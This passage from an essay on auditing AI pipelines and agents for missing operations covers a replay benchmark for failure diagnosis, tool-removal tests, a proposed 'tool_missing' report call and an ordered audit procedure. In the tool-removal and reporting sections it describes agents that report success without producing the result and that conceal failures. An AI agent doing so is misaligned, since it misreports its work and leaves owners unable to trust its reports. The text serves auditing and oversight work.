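In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replay to test how well models diagnose failures. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which a small model had failed. A second model reads the run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the exact situation before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the original action as a control, because agents sometimes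 succeed on a second try. If the new action leads to success in four of its five replays and the original action in one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. By contrast, Canale and Soulis cite a finding that naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks that use labels. Replay is therefore much harder to pass with a shortcut.

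A successful repair shows that the change worked, but it doesn't show that the step caused the original failure. The benchmark doesn't cover missing tools, since its designers checked that every task has a correct solution. An auditor could adapt it by supplying the result of an operation the agent lacks, such as a sorted list, and comparing the effect with that of a placebo. This would apply the invented example above to agents, but none of these studies has tried it.

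### What the owner of an agent can measure

The owner can remove one tool from a test copy of the system and rerun old tasks. Researchers have removed both tools and whole agents, mainly to create impossible tasks or to measure how much an agent contributes. If the agent fails and says why, only that tool was doing the job. If it succeeds through the shell, the shell can do the job too, possibly without the tool's checks. If it reports success without producing the result, it is covering up the gap. Removing tools can't directly reveal an operation that never had a tool, but it can test the owner's other audit checks, because the owner knows exactly what is missing.

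The remaining measures are proposals that follow from the cases in earlier sections, and none of the studies discussed here tests them as audit methods.

One way to find a missing operation is to track the share of work that goes through general-purpose tools and sort that work by purpose. If a quarter of the scripts that a shop's agent writes are for merging customer records, merging probably deserves its own tool. A high share isn't a fault in itself, since a designer may have meant the agent to explore data through the shell. Sorting by purpose also requires scripts that are readable enough for someone to tell what they were for.

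An audit can also give agents a way to report a missing tool, such as a "tool_missing" call with a field for what they needed. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed fewer failures when they no longer had to answer in a fixed format, which suggests that a way to report missing tools would help. Agents might still report a tool as missing when a task is merely difficult, or say nothing because they have found a substitute. The owner can estimate how reliable the reports are by secretly removing a known tool and seeing how often agents report it missing.

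Finally, the owner can record how long people spend preparing an agent's inputs and correcting its outputs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge showed why this matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about how to support.

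Suppose an agent handles 200 refunds a week and staff spend ten hours correcting them. If eight of those hours go on finding out which of several people with the same name is the customer, the missing operation is probably identifying customers. The agent's accuracy might look excellent if the owner measures it only after staff have corrected its work. People tend not to notice small repairs, so their estimates from memory of the time spent will probably be too low.

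### An order for the tests

The cheaper tests can narrow down where to use the expensive ones. A sensible order is:

1. List the operations that the task requires, working from real questions and not from the toolkit. Group the questions by the operations they need. An operation with no owner is only a suspect at this stage, because the list may divide the work differently from the system.
2. Check whether the existing components could perform it. If they are fixed functions in a small language, an unrealisability proof can show that no program will work. The auditor can then stop looking for a component that has absorbed the operation, and look for people or stored answers that fill the gap.
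3. Correct each component's output in turn, and feed its original output back in as a control. If only one type of question gets worse, that component was probably doing extra work for it. If nothing gets worse, a later component may still be doing the work.
4. Supply the result of the suspected operation. If the lost accuracy comes back, the system needed that result, though the component may not have produced it in a separate step.
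5. Hide the information that the operation needs from each later component. A loss on the same type of question suggests that the component was performing the operation, provided that hiding something irrelevant does no harm.
6. For agents, read a sample of successful and failed runs, and replay some of them with one change. A transcript can suggest an explanation, and a replay can test it.
7. After any repair, go back to step 3, because retraining may have moved the work again.

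Throughout an audit, comparing outputs with the correct ones can show what a component does instead of its assigned job. An auditor who can't intervene in the system, for example because a supplier controls it, can only compare results across types of question and read any existing records. This can suggest absorbed work but can't confirm it.

### What to do about a missing operation

Adding the operation is usually best when someone can define it precisely and test it separately. In the invented pipeline, sorting by length takes one line of ordinary code. But the designer also has to train "find" to return full lists, because adding a component doesn't by itself move the work out of "find". To confirm the repair, the auditor can supply the correct full lists again and check that the "longest" score no longer drops.

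Sometimes nobody can define the leftover work well enough to build a component for it. For example, a bird expert may recognise a species from its general appearance but be unable to list the features they relied on. In such cases, the designer can give the work a labelled place, such as an error node, a side channel that users can switch off, a catch-all module that records each use, or a member of staff with time set aside for it. The label lets users see which answers depended on the work, even though it doesn't explain the work.

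The designer can also narrow the task. The pipeline could accept only counting questions and refuse the rest, but it would lose the 45 correct answers about the longest item. That seems a large loss for football reports. Narrowing the task is more reasonable for the model that recommends cancer treatment without a concept for whether the cancer has spread. The hospital could limit that model to grading tumours and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor who has the scans.
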